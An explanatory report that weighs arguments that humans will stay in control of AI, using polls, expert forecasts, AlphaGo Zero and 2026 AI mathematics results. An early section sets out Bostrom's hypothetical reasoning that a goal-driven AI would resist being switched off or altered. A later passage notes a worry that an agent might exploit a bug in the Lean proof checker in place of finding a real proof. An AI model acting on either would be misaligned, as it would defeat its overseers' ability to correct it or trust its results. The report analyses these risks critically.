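# How arguments that humans will stay in control of AI have fared since the mid-2010s

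## What was claimed, by whom, and how the claims can be checked

Artificial intelligence (AI) usually refers to computer systems that perform tasks or make decisions that normally take human intelligence. The question of whether people would stay in charge of such machines is about as old as the machines. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, raised it in the early 1950s, and it remained a minority interest for about sixty years. In 2009 a leading association of AI researchers convened a panel on it. In its summary, which Yampolskiy (2021) quotes at length in *AI Risk Skepticism*, the panel recorded "overall skepticism" about any large-scale loss of control.

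The question of whether humans will stay in control of AI reached a wide public in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*. *The Economist*'s reviewer found the implications "far-reaching enough to deserve hard thinking". The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk also warned about AI, and over the next five years many scientists, executives and commentators replied that there was little to fear.

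A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Bostrom's case for worrying about one rests on two further ideas. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example that making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to refuse addresses divisible by 17. The second is the instrumental goal, which a system pursues because it helps with another goal, as staying switched on helps a machine finish its task. Roughly, the argument is that people are bad at stating exactly what they want, so a machine may end up with a goal slightly different from the one they had in mind. Being switched off or altered would get in the way of that goal, whatever it is, so the machine would have a reason to prevent it, and a superintelligence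 would be very good at doing so.

Humans are in control of AI, as the term is used here, if they can decide what AI systems do, correct and stop them, and keep the final say over decisions that matter. Control differs from alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. A badly aligned system can still be under control if somebody notices and stops it. People might also have no power to stop a system that does exactly what they want. Two common proposals for keeping control are containment, which means keeping a system in an environment from which it cannot affect the outside world, and a human in the loop, a person who must approve, or can override, what the system does. Both are harder to arrange for an AI agent, which pursues a task over many steps by using software, the internet or other tools, than for a program that only answers questions.

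### Where the arguments are written down

People who expected humans to stay in control of AI usually gave their reasons briefly, often in a sentence or two, in interviews, conference talks and opinion pieces. Their opponents did most of the work of collecting these arguments.

In October 2019, Russell adapted *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* from his book *Human Compatible*. The article collects several such claims and names the people who made them. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared the worry to one about overpopulation on Mars. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, saw no reason for machines to have a self-preservation instinct. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker trusted the safety culture of advanced societies, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that a program could be clever enough to subvert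 society without understanding the trouble it was causing. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, thought the phrase "smarter than humans" was meaningless.

Russell charges that all of them "have failed to explain why" a superintelligence would necessarily remain under human control. He is right, but "necessarily" is his word, and it sets a high standard. Ng's claim that the matter could wait is weaker than a claim that people will always be in charge. Some of the other quotations are barely about control. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, was talking about the balance of the debate when he complained that people who predict doom overlook the benefits of AI. Russell also opens with arguments that he says "hardly merit refutation", such as the one that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, so a sceptic could fairly ask for stronger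 examples.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, aimed for completeness. His survey builds on earlier lists, the oldest of which is Turing's, and sorts 35 named objections into six groups: objections about priorities, technical objections, objections about safety research, ethical objections, objections he attributes to bias, and miscellaneous ones. The technical group is the largest, with 13 entries, and contains most of the claims about control. The survey is very useful as an inventory but less useful as a guide to what the sceptics meant, because Yampolskiy likens them to people who deny climate change and spends several pages on their ignorance and conflicts of interest before he reaches their arguments.

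Yampolskiy returned to the subject two years later in *AI Risk Skepticism – A Comprehensive Survey* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023). The survey separates denial (dismissing the idea that any danger exists) from scepticism (granting the danger but doubting its extent). This distinction is useful because Ng's position differs from that of someone who thinks the whole subject is science fiction. But the survey then arranges all the arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion", which leaves no category for an argument that turns out to be right.

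*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* is the shortest and most careful of the four collections. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) take three arguments from the popular press, write each one out as numbered premises with a conclusion, and test the premises in turn. They say that they are reconstructing a line of thought and that no single critic need hold all of it. They too find the arguments unconvincing, and one member of the team works for an advocacy group that campaigned for a pause in AI development, so they are not neutral either. Their procedure is still the right one, because a reader who disagrees with them can see which numbered line to dispute.

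### What people expected

Surveys from the 2010s suggest that doubts about whether humans would stay in control of AI extended beyond a few philosophers.

The best of them is American. YouGov surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 adults between 6 and 14 June 2018, and Zhang and Dafoe (2019) analysed the answers in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. YouGov asked about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, which is a much lower bar than superintelligence. Respondents rated how positive or negative the overall long-run impact on humanity would be if such machines existed one day. Some 22% chose "on balance bad" and another 12% chose "extremely bad", an option whose wording included possible human extinction. In total, 34% expected harm, 26% expected good and 18% did not know. On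 whether to develop such machines at all, 31% were in favour and 27% against.

The public was, if anything, more worried than the specialists. Zhang and Dafoe compared their results with a 2016 survey of AI researchers, who on average gave an extremely good outcome a 27% chance and an extremely bad one 9%. The comparison is loose because the two surveys structured their questions differently, but the researchers leaned towards expecting benefit while the public leaned towards expecting harm. The public also expected high-level machine intelligence to arrive much sooner than the researchers did. In Zhang and Dafoe's sample, 39% of men supported building it but only 25% of women did, which does not fit Pinker's earlier suggestion that it was largely men who worried about advanced AI. Of all respondents, 82% agreed that AI, robots or both need careful management, slightly below the 88% who had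 said so in the European Union the year before.

None of those questions was about control as such. Two canvasses of experts by the Pew Research Center and Elon University came closer. Both invited people from a database and counted whoever replied, and their organisers call them unscientific. In the summer of 2018, Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans*, asked 979 technologists, business leaders, researchers and activists whether AI would leave most people better off by 2030, or would "lessen human autonomy and agency to such an extent" that they would not be. 63% chose the hopeful answer and 37% the other. Neither answer fit a person who expected to be richer but less free. In written comments, most respondents, hopeful or not, expressed concern about AI's long-term effects, and loss of control over one's own life comes first in the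 organisers' list of concerns.

The second canvass ran from 29 June to 8 August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, and this time asked about control. Anderson and Rainie (2023), in *The Future of Human Agency*, asked whether by 2035 smart machines and AI systems would be "designed to allow humans to easily be in control" of most of the technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of the 540 people who responded, 56% said no and 44% said yes.

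Few of the explanations behind the 56% involve a machine escaping human control. The common ones were that powerful companies and governments have little reason to give users control, that people like convenience and let opaque systems choose for them, and that the technology is too complicated for most people to control. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University thought the open question in 2035 would be which humans are in control. A company that runs its AI as it pleases, to its customers' frustration, counts as a loss of control in this canvass but as human control in the argument over superintelligence. The 44% mostly put their faith in regulation, digital literacy and the market.

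By 2025 pollsters were asking Americans about the stronger claim. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports a Yahoo/YouGov poll from late that year in which 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become "so intellectually advanced that humans won't be able to control it anymore", and 61% thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence". The two figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of the sample called both things likely. The two beliefs can be reconciled with some effort, since a machine might escape control without being smarter than people, but it is more likely that many people have no settled view and agree with whatever statement they are shown. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, is consistent with this explanation, since a majority of its respondents expected somebody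 to build superhuman AI.

Questions about worry give steadier results than questions about forecasts. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69% of 1,509 adults surveyed in the summer of 2025 were at least somewhat concerned about "AI dominating humans". The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were concerned in September 2026 that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, though, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten think it extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control. That preference is equally consistent with confidence that the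 government will manage it and with fear that it won't.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers in a poll that closed on 15 July 2026. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* gives the number of respondents, and the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 33% of them expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. That is about 37 people from an unusual group, too few to support strong conclusions. The question was still the most exact one about control, because it distinguished a permanent loss from a lapse that people notice and repair.

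These questions differ too much for the answers to form a trend, but they show that the public, at least, was divided in 2018 over whether humans would stay in control of AI, and was still divided in 2026.

### How to rate an argument about "always"

We have to examine people's arguments, rather than opinion polls, to judge whether they had good reasons to be confident that humans would stay in control of AI. Whether those reasons were sound is a separate question from whether humans are still in control.

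A premise is a reason that an argument gives for its conclusion. A conclusion can be true even when the premise is false. Someone who believes the ice on a lake is a foot thick may conclude that he can walk across it, and do so safely on three inches. It would still be unwise to rely on his premise and drive a truck across. Russell's list includes the opposite case, an argument that machines have never killed millions of people and therefore, "by induction", never will. Its premise is true but doesn't support the conclusion.

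This report therefore rates each premise separately, on the evidence up to December 2026. A premise *held* if events confirmed it and *failed* if they contradicted it. It *partly held* if it was true of some systems or settings and false of others. It remains *untested* if the situation it describes has not occurred, which is inevitable for some premises about superintelligence.

Each argument first needs to be stated in its strongest form because, as Russell's calculators example shows, refuting the weakest version proves nothing about the others. The opposite danger is defending an argument so broadly that nothing could refute it. Swoboda and colleagues run into this with what they call the Argument from Human Frailty. Its first premise is that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through some human failing, such as carelessness or malice. They offer a counterexample in which several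 research groups each behave sensibly, but their separate results combine into something dangerous. A defender can reply that failing to coordinate is a human failing too. But a defender who answers every counterexample this way makes the premise true by definition, and therefore uninformative. A premise is worth rating only if one can say beforehand what would count against it.

The verdicts apply to arguments, not to the people who made them. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't simply notice a murderous AI and turn the computers off. By 2023, as Swoboda and colleagues note, he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of what malicious people might do with it. His change of mind does not settle whether his 2016 argument was good.

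Many of the premises in these arguments are claims that something cannot happen or never would, so a single clear case in ten years of evidence is enough to refute one. The conclusion is that people will always be in control. One irrecoverable loss of control would refute it, but no number of years without one can establish it, because the claim covers all the years still to come.

A decade in which humans keep control of AI is weak evidence that they will keep it for good. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of permanently losing control were 5% each year, independent of other years. The chance of keeping control for ten years would then be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a clean decade would be more likely than not even at that level of risk. Over fifty years, the chance would drop to about 8%. A clean decade does count against very high yearly risks, since at 30% a year it would happen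 less than 3% of the time, but it barely helps distinguish a 5% risk from no risk. This calculation also assumes that the yearly risk stays constant. If it grows as AI becomes more capable, the early years are even weaker evidence about the later ones.

Eight arguments for lasting human control recur in the collections and in the public debate of 2014 to 2019:

1. A machine cannot outdo its maker.
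2. It is too far off to matter.
3. We can always switch it off.
4. We would never allow a dangerous machine.
5. It would be tested and contained first.
6. It will have no wish to take over.
7. A smart machine would share our aims and cooperate.
8. People working with machines will keep the upper hand.

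## "A machine cannot outdo its maker"

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She warned readers not to exaggerate its powers. It could not originate anything, she wrote, but it could "do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Turing, who called this Lady Lovelace's objection, replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him.

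As a reason to expect lasting human control, the claim that a machine cannot outdo its maker runs roughly as follows. A computer only carries out instructions that people write, so somebody must already have known how to do whatever it can do. A person who knows everything the machine knows can see what it is about to do and forbid it. The first premise is still true of the newest systems, in which every operation follows from a program and the numbers it works on. But it does not follow that somebody already knew how to do everything the machine can do.

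Two people who knew the machines of their day argued about this in the journal *Science* in 1960. One was Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and must therefore stay subject to its makers. Wiener argued that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". Part of his evidence was a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, could beat its programmer.

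That man was Arthur Samuel of IBM, who disagreed in a reply published in September of the same year. In the abridged text in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that a machine has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He attributes any intentions it seems to have to the programmer, either directly or as "subsidiary intentions" derived from the programmer's own by rules the programmer set.

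Samuel had already lost to his own checkers program when he made this claim. He had reported the program's success in 1959, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. He had given it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter in a position, but not how much each feature mattered, because he did not know. If "put in" refers to skill, his program disproves the claim. If it refers to purpose, he has a better case, since the program pursued only the goal he had chosen, winning at checkers.

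The old slogan contains a claim about knowledge (a program can know only what its programmer knows) and a claim about goals (any goal a machine pursues came from people). In the 2010s, people added a claim about limits, that nothing could be smarter than humans or that "smarter than humans" has no meaning. The claim about goals belongs with the argument that AI will not want to take over, though Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" already look much like instrumental goals.

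### How a program comes to know more than its programmer

Suppose a programmer wants the prime factors of a twelve-digit number. She writes a short program that tries one candidate after another and tests each by division. She does not know the factors and has not written them into the program, but it finds them when it runs.

Learning applies the same method to the program's own settings, so the candidates are now values for adjustable numbers called weights. In the checkers and chess programs that Wiener describes, the weights set how much the machine's evaluation of a position depended on the pieces, their command of the board and their mobility. From time to time the machine stopped playing, went through the record of past games, worked out which weighting corresponded best to wins, and continued with that one. The programmer chose what to adjust, how to adjust it and what counted as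 success, but after enough rounds the weights contained knowledge about the game that nobody had put there.

All this depends on the fact that testing an answer is often much easier than finding one. For example, even a poor player can tell who won a game.

The clearest demonstration came in October 2017 from DeepMind, Google's sister company in London. Its program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one in March 2016. But AlphaGo had first learned from human experts' games, so a follower of Lovelace could still argue that its skill came from those experts. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, was trained without any human games.

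Silver and colleagues (2017) describe the procedure in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A neural network, whose weights are random at the start, takes in a board position and produces two things: *p*, a probability for each possible move, and *v*, a forecast of who will win. Before each move the program uses them to guide a search of about 1,600 simulated continuations. Looking ahead exposes some blunders, so the search gives a better set of move probabilities, *π*. The program plays both sides until the game ends and the rules determine the result, *z*. Training then changes the weights so as to reduce

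(*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p*

together with a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large. The left-hand part is large when the network forecast the wrong winner. The right-hand part is large when the network gave a low probability to moves that the search preferred. A slightly better network makes the next search slightly better, which in turn gives the network better targets to learn from.

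After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. DeepMind also trained a comparable network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught network was beating it within a day of training.

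DeepMind's engineers gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go, the network design, the search and the definition of winning, but no knowledge of how to play well. The premise that a program is limited to its programmer's knowledge had already failed by 1959, yet people were still repeating it in the 2010s, more than half a century later.

### The mathematics of 2026

Games are easy for a learning machine because the rules are short and a computer can play millions of games. In 2018 it was reasonable to think that research was different. Pinker wrote that year, in *Enlightenment Now*, that each AI program was an "idiot savant", unable to leap to problems it was not set up to solve. Mathematics is a good test of whether AI can do research, because a proof has to be new to be valuable and other people can check it.

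In 1946 the mathematician Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives about 2*n*. Erdős found that a suitably scaled grid does slightly better. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than that, so the count would never grow like *n* raised to a fixed power above 1. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture by producing arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, for infinitely many *n* and some fixed δ above zero. The original proof gave no value for δ, but the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that 0.014 works.

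*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea. The construction starts with a lattice, a regular array of points, in a space that consists of many copies of the plane. The lattice is chosen so that many of the steps between its points have length exactly 1 in every copy at once. All the lattice points in a bounded region are then reduced to their positions in one of the copies. Any two points that differed by one of these steps now lie exactly one unit apart in an ordinary plane. If there are enough of these steps, there are more such pairs than Erdős's conjecture allows. The model obtained lattices of this kind from algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the ordinary whole numbers, and let the number of dimensions grow without limit.

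Nine mathematicians checked the argument in the traditional way and published a shorter version of their own. One of them, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the model's argument to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation had a human submitted it (*Automation Without Understanding*, 2026). Alon and colleagues report that the model generated the mathematics in one shot and that people then improved the presentation using another AI tool. OpenAI adds that the model was general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics, and that its staff had tried it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

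Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Alon and colleagues likewise trace the crucial ideas to earlier number theorists. The ingredients were in the training data, as a modern Lovelace could point out, but the answer was not, and most experts believed the opposite of it. Human mathematicians also work mostly with tools they inherited. The discovery does not seem to have been a fluke of one secret model, either. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a paper on a research system that runs many AI agents, reports that the system reached the same central construction using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, though it calls the 22-page result a draft.

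The Jacobian conjecture, disproved in July, is the clearest example of how much harder it can be to find a result than to check it. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point (*z*₁, *z*₂, *z*₃) to another point. It holds that if such a map never merges points that are very close together, it never merges points that are far apart either. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes out a three-dimensional map, found with Anthropic's Fable model, that sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place. Part of the check is easy to do by hand. The last coordinate of the map is 2*z*₁ − 3*z*₁²*z*₂ − *z*₁³*z*₃, which is 0 at the first point and 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 at the second.

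Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, calculates that as many as 1,329 coefficients must all equal zero for the map to behave well close up, while a polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He concludes that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find the example. A brief calculation is enough to confirm that the example works.

Two other results came with formal proofs, which a computer can check step by step. Both concern incompressible fluids. The Euler equations describe such fluids without internal friction, and the Navier-Stokes equations include it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow with no outside force acting on it can break down after a finite time. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released proofs, made with heavy use of AI, that it can in both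 cases. Matei Coiculescu worked with them on the Euler proof. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, calls the Euler proof human-readable. The Navier-Stokes proof starts from a computer-built approximate solution and shows how to turn it into an exact one. Tao finds its general strategy clear but thinks it still needs a proper write-up.

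The best known of the 2026 results concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from one well-understood family, lie on a single line. These zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Anthropic asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the proportion of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American reported that Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work along the way, and that the people overseeing it did little more than encourage it. The mathematician James Maynard saw no way to prove the hypothesis itself with those methods.

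The successful proof came from Alpöge, also on 20 November, after months of joint work with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement at length. In it, Alpöge describes choosing two ideas to combine and steering the work to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

The product was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It was too long for anyone to referee by reading. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it over the following day. They confirmed that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, and dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was that same statement. Several programs, written by different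 people in different programming languages, then checked the exported proof. Two of these programs have themselves been proved never to accept a false proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, in which all 175,187 files compiled and the theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms.

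The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims made for AI, draws a different lesson. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, points out that an exceptional mathematician guided the whole process, and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. Claude's failed solo attempt is some evidence for this. But other results needed far less guidance. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a contrast between Alpöge's months of work and the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Marcus's claim is also much weaker than Lovelace's. If Claude had known only what its makers knew, there would have been no proof, because none of them had one.

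### "Smarter than humans"

Kelly made the claim about limits in a 2017 essay for *Wired*, "The Myth of a Superhuman AI". He argued that intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which most people could not do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people. Since intelligence has no single scale, he argued, it is meaningless to say that a machine is more intelligent than a person.

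Kelly is right that intelligence has no single scale, but it does not follow that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. If one person scores at least as high as another on every ability and higher on some, the first is more capable, and no overall score is needed. Even when each is better at some things, a contest between them usually depends on only a few abilities. Russell replied that "smarter than gorillas" would be just as meaningless, and that would not protect gorillas from humans. The claim that the comparison is meaningless has failed as a reason for confidence that humans will stay in control.

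In 2016, a panel of researchers wrote in passing that superhuman robots were not on the horizon and probably not even possible. The remark appeared in the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-running project at Stanford University. This is an empirical claim, but if it refers to superintelligence, it remains untested, because none exists. Still, anyone who thinks superhuman AI is impossible now needs to explain what would stop machines from doing in other fields what they have done in Go and number theory, and the panel identified no such barrier.

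Pinker's "idiot savant" is the most defensible version of this argument. It described the programs of 2018 well, including AlphaGo Zero, which could only play Go, but it does not describe a general-purpose model that solved a famous geometry problem when somebody happened to try it. The premise partly held, though, because abilities remain very uneven. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raises the possibility that skill at the hardest mathematics carries over to programming and not much further, so that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding.

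### What dependence on people is worth

The best remaining defence is that all of these systems still depend on people. They learn from what people have written, work on problems people set, and run on chips and electricity people supply. OpenAI similarly says in its announcement of the unit distance result that people choose the problems that matter and decide what to pursue next.

AI systems do depend on people, but some kinds of dependence give people more control than others. A model mostly stops depending on human data once it is trained, because it keeps what it has learned even if people withhold further data. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. Dependence on people for objectives and hardware continues while a system runs, so it does give people a means of control. The arguments about the off switch and about what a machine would want address whether people would use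 that control in time.

Dependence also does not guarantee obedience. Wiener's example was the educated Greek slave in a Roman household, who relied on his master in every legal and material way but must often have directed him. Wiener wrote that we want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

A machine can outdo its maker and still be under human control. Chess programs have beaten their programmers for decades, and the programmers can still close them. Williams recalls that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing equipment to do it. When the proof came, Alpöge had chosen the problem, and he discussed the timing of the announcement with Anthropic's leadership. People were in control throughout, even though the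 machine had done mathematics that they could not.

They do lose one form of control, which is knowing in advance what the machine knows. Wiener expected this. He conceded that people might eventually understand any machine they build, but warned that they could do so long after it had finished its task, too late for their criticism to help. The Riemann proof fits his description. Tao ranked it the least digested of the three results of 20 November. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, itself written with AI help, still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

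In mathematics the delay does little harm, because a small trusted program can check a proof that nobody understands. Even so, Joachim Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that some people began to wonder that year whether an AI agent might exploit a bug in the proof assistant Lean instead of finding a real proof. He has not seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to, but he built a checker with a proof of its own correctness as a precaution. Nobody has a test nearly as good for a business plan, a change to a company's security settings or an agent's account of its own work.

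## "It is too far off to matter"

A sceptic can accept that machines may one day outdo their makers and still argue that the day is a long way off. Ng made this argument with his remark about overpopulation on Mars. He was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu when he made the remark at a conference in March 2016, according to Higginbotham's *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016). In a longer version, quoted in the forum post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, he granted that Mars might have this problem in a few hundred years but thought it "just not productive to work on that right now". His reason, given in an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, was that he saw no "realistic path" from the systems his field was building to the machines that Musk and Hawking feared.

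Ng argued that capable AI is too remote for its control to be a question yet. Other sceptics relied more on the expectation that people would see dangerous AI coming in time to prepare for it. The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) quotes LeCun as saying that until somebody has "a hint of a beginning of a design" for autonomous systems of real intelligence, "we are arguing about the sex of angels".

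The case for waiting is stronger than the joke about Mars suggests. Safety engineers need to know roughly what they are making safe, and in 2016 nobody knew how a superintelligence would work. Attention is also limited, and Ng complained that hype about evil AI was covering up a much more serious problem, the loss of jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). Earlier predictions that human-level AI was close had also been wrong. In Stanford HAI's interview *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), Etzioni recalled that when an early program proved theorems of formal logic, people thought human-level intelligence was just around the corner, but half a century later it still had not arrived.

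But a long wait leads to lasting human control only if people use the time to prepare. Ng advised people to work on something else, so the more they followed his advice, the less useful the extra time was.

### How early is early enough

Russell replied to Ng that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defence, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take. He also thought Mars was the wrong comparison, because nobody was trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies and universities were already spending heavily to make AI more capable.

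The same reasoning works when the date is uncertain. If preparation takes ten years, the risk of finishing too late is the chance that capable AI arrives within ten years of the start. Müller and Bostrom surveyed 170 people in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2022 and a 50% chance by about 2040. On those figures, ten years of preparation that began in 2012 had a one in ten chance of finishing too late, which is worrying even to someone who doesn't believe AI is close. If preparation began in 2030, the chance would be about one in two.

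In *Human Compatible*, Russell guessed that superintelligence was about eighty years away, and called this more conservative than the typical researcher's view. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the guess in his 2020 review, *Russell’s Human Compatible*, and makes the best objection to Russell's asteroid comparison. Astronomers know what an asteroid is and can work out when it will hit. Hanson thought Russell's warning was more like a warning about nuclear weapons in the year 1500, far too early for anyone to do much useful about them. He thought it better to gather general resources and wait, since people would know a lot more a decade before superintelligence arrived.

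Hanson had a point, since Russell built his case around machines that pursue a fixed objective, which at best roughly describes chatbots that learn from human text. But waiting until the last decade before advanced AI arrives works only if someone can tell when that decade has begun.

### The experts' dates

Etzioni tried to settle the matter with a one-question survey. In March 2016 the main American association of AI researchers asked 193 of its fellows, on his behalf, when "we will achieve Superintelligence". Of the 80 replies listed in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

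Later that year Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about threats. Russell had taken part in the survey and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni was counting him among the unworried. They wrote that by the same logic people should ignore climate change. They were right, since the replies show that most of these fellows did not think superintelligence was imminent, and neither Russell nor Bostrom had said it was.

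Other researchers asked for dates and probabilities. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, suspected that Müller and Bostrom's respondents were biased toward early dates, because 72 of the 170 came from a conference on building general intelligence. His own AI experts gave even odds by 2061, while readers of a news article about a poker-playing program gave even odds by 2039. Walsh concluded that society might have more time to prepare than the public feared, and that public expectations "may need to be dampened".

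For several years the researchers' estimated dates hardly moved, and some moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which new respondents gave even odds by 2060, while researchers who had also answered in 2016 moved their combined estimate from 2062 to 2076. The large revision came after the release of ChatGPT. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023 and arrived at 2047, thirteen years earlier than in their survey of the year before.

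The American public's answers from 2018, in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* (a chapter of Zhang and Dafoe's report), were the earliest of all.

| Survey | Who answered | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people, many from a conference on general intelligence | 2040–2050 |
| First survey in the series by Grace and colleagues, 2016 | AI researchers | 2061 |
| Walsh, 2017 | 200 AI researchers | 2061 |
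| Walsh, 2017 | 101 robotics researchers | 2065 |
| Walsh, 2017 | 548 readers of a news site | 2039 |
| GovAI, 2018 | 2,000 American adults | 2026 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | AI researchers new to the survey | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | AI researchers | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI researchers | 2047 |

The definitions differ from row to row, and the forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and others what the probability would be after a given number of years. The first group's answers put even odds 17 years away, and the second group's put them 34 years away. The date was 2047 when the question was about machines taking over every task, but 2116 when it was about every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and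 Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts on AI have no track record at predicting this event. "Decades away" was a fair summary of what researchers thought in the 2010s, but weak support for a decision to wait.

### Did the public know better?

The median American in GovAI's sample gave high-level machine intelligence a 54% chance of arriving by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068.

Part of the gap between the public and the researchers may come from how the surveys defined the machines. GovAI asked the public about machines that beat the median human, while the 2016 survey asked researchers about machines that beat all humans at everything. GovAI doubts that this explains much, and cites a pilot survey in which Americans also gave early dates. But the pilot asked about machines that work "as successfully as the average human can", which is also an easier standard than the researchers were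 given, so it does little to show whether the definition matters. The question format may have narrowed the gap, because GovAI asked for probabilities at fixed dates, and researchers give later dates when they answer in that form.

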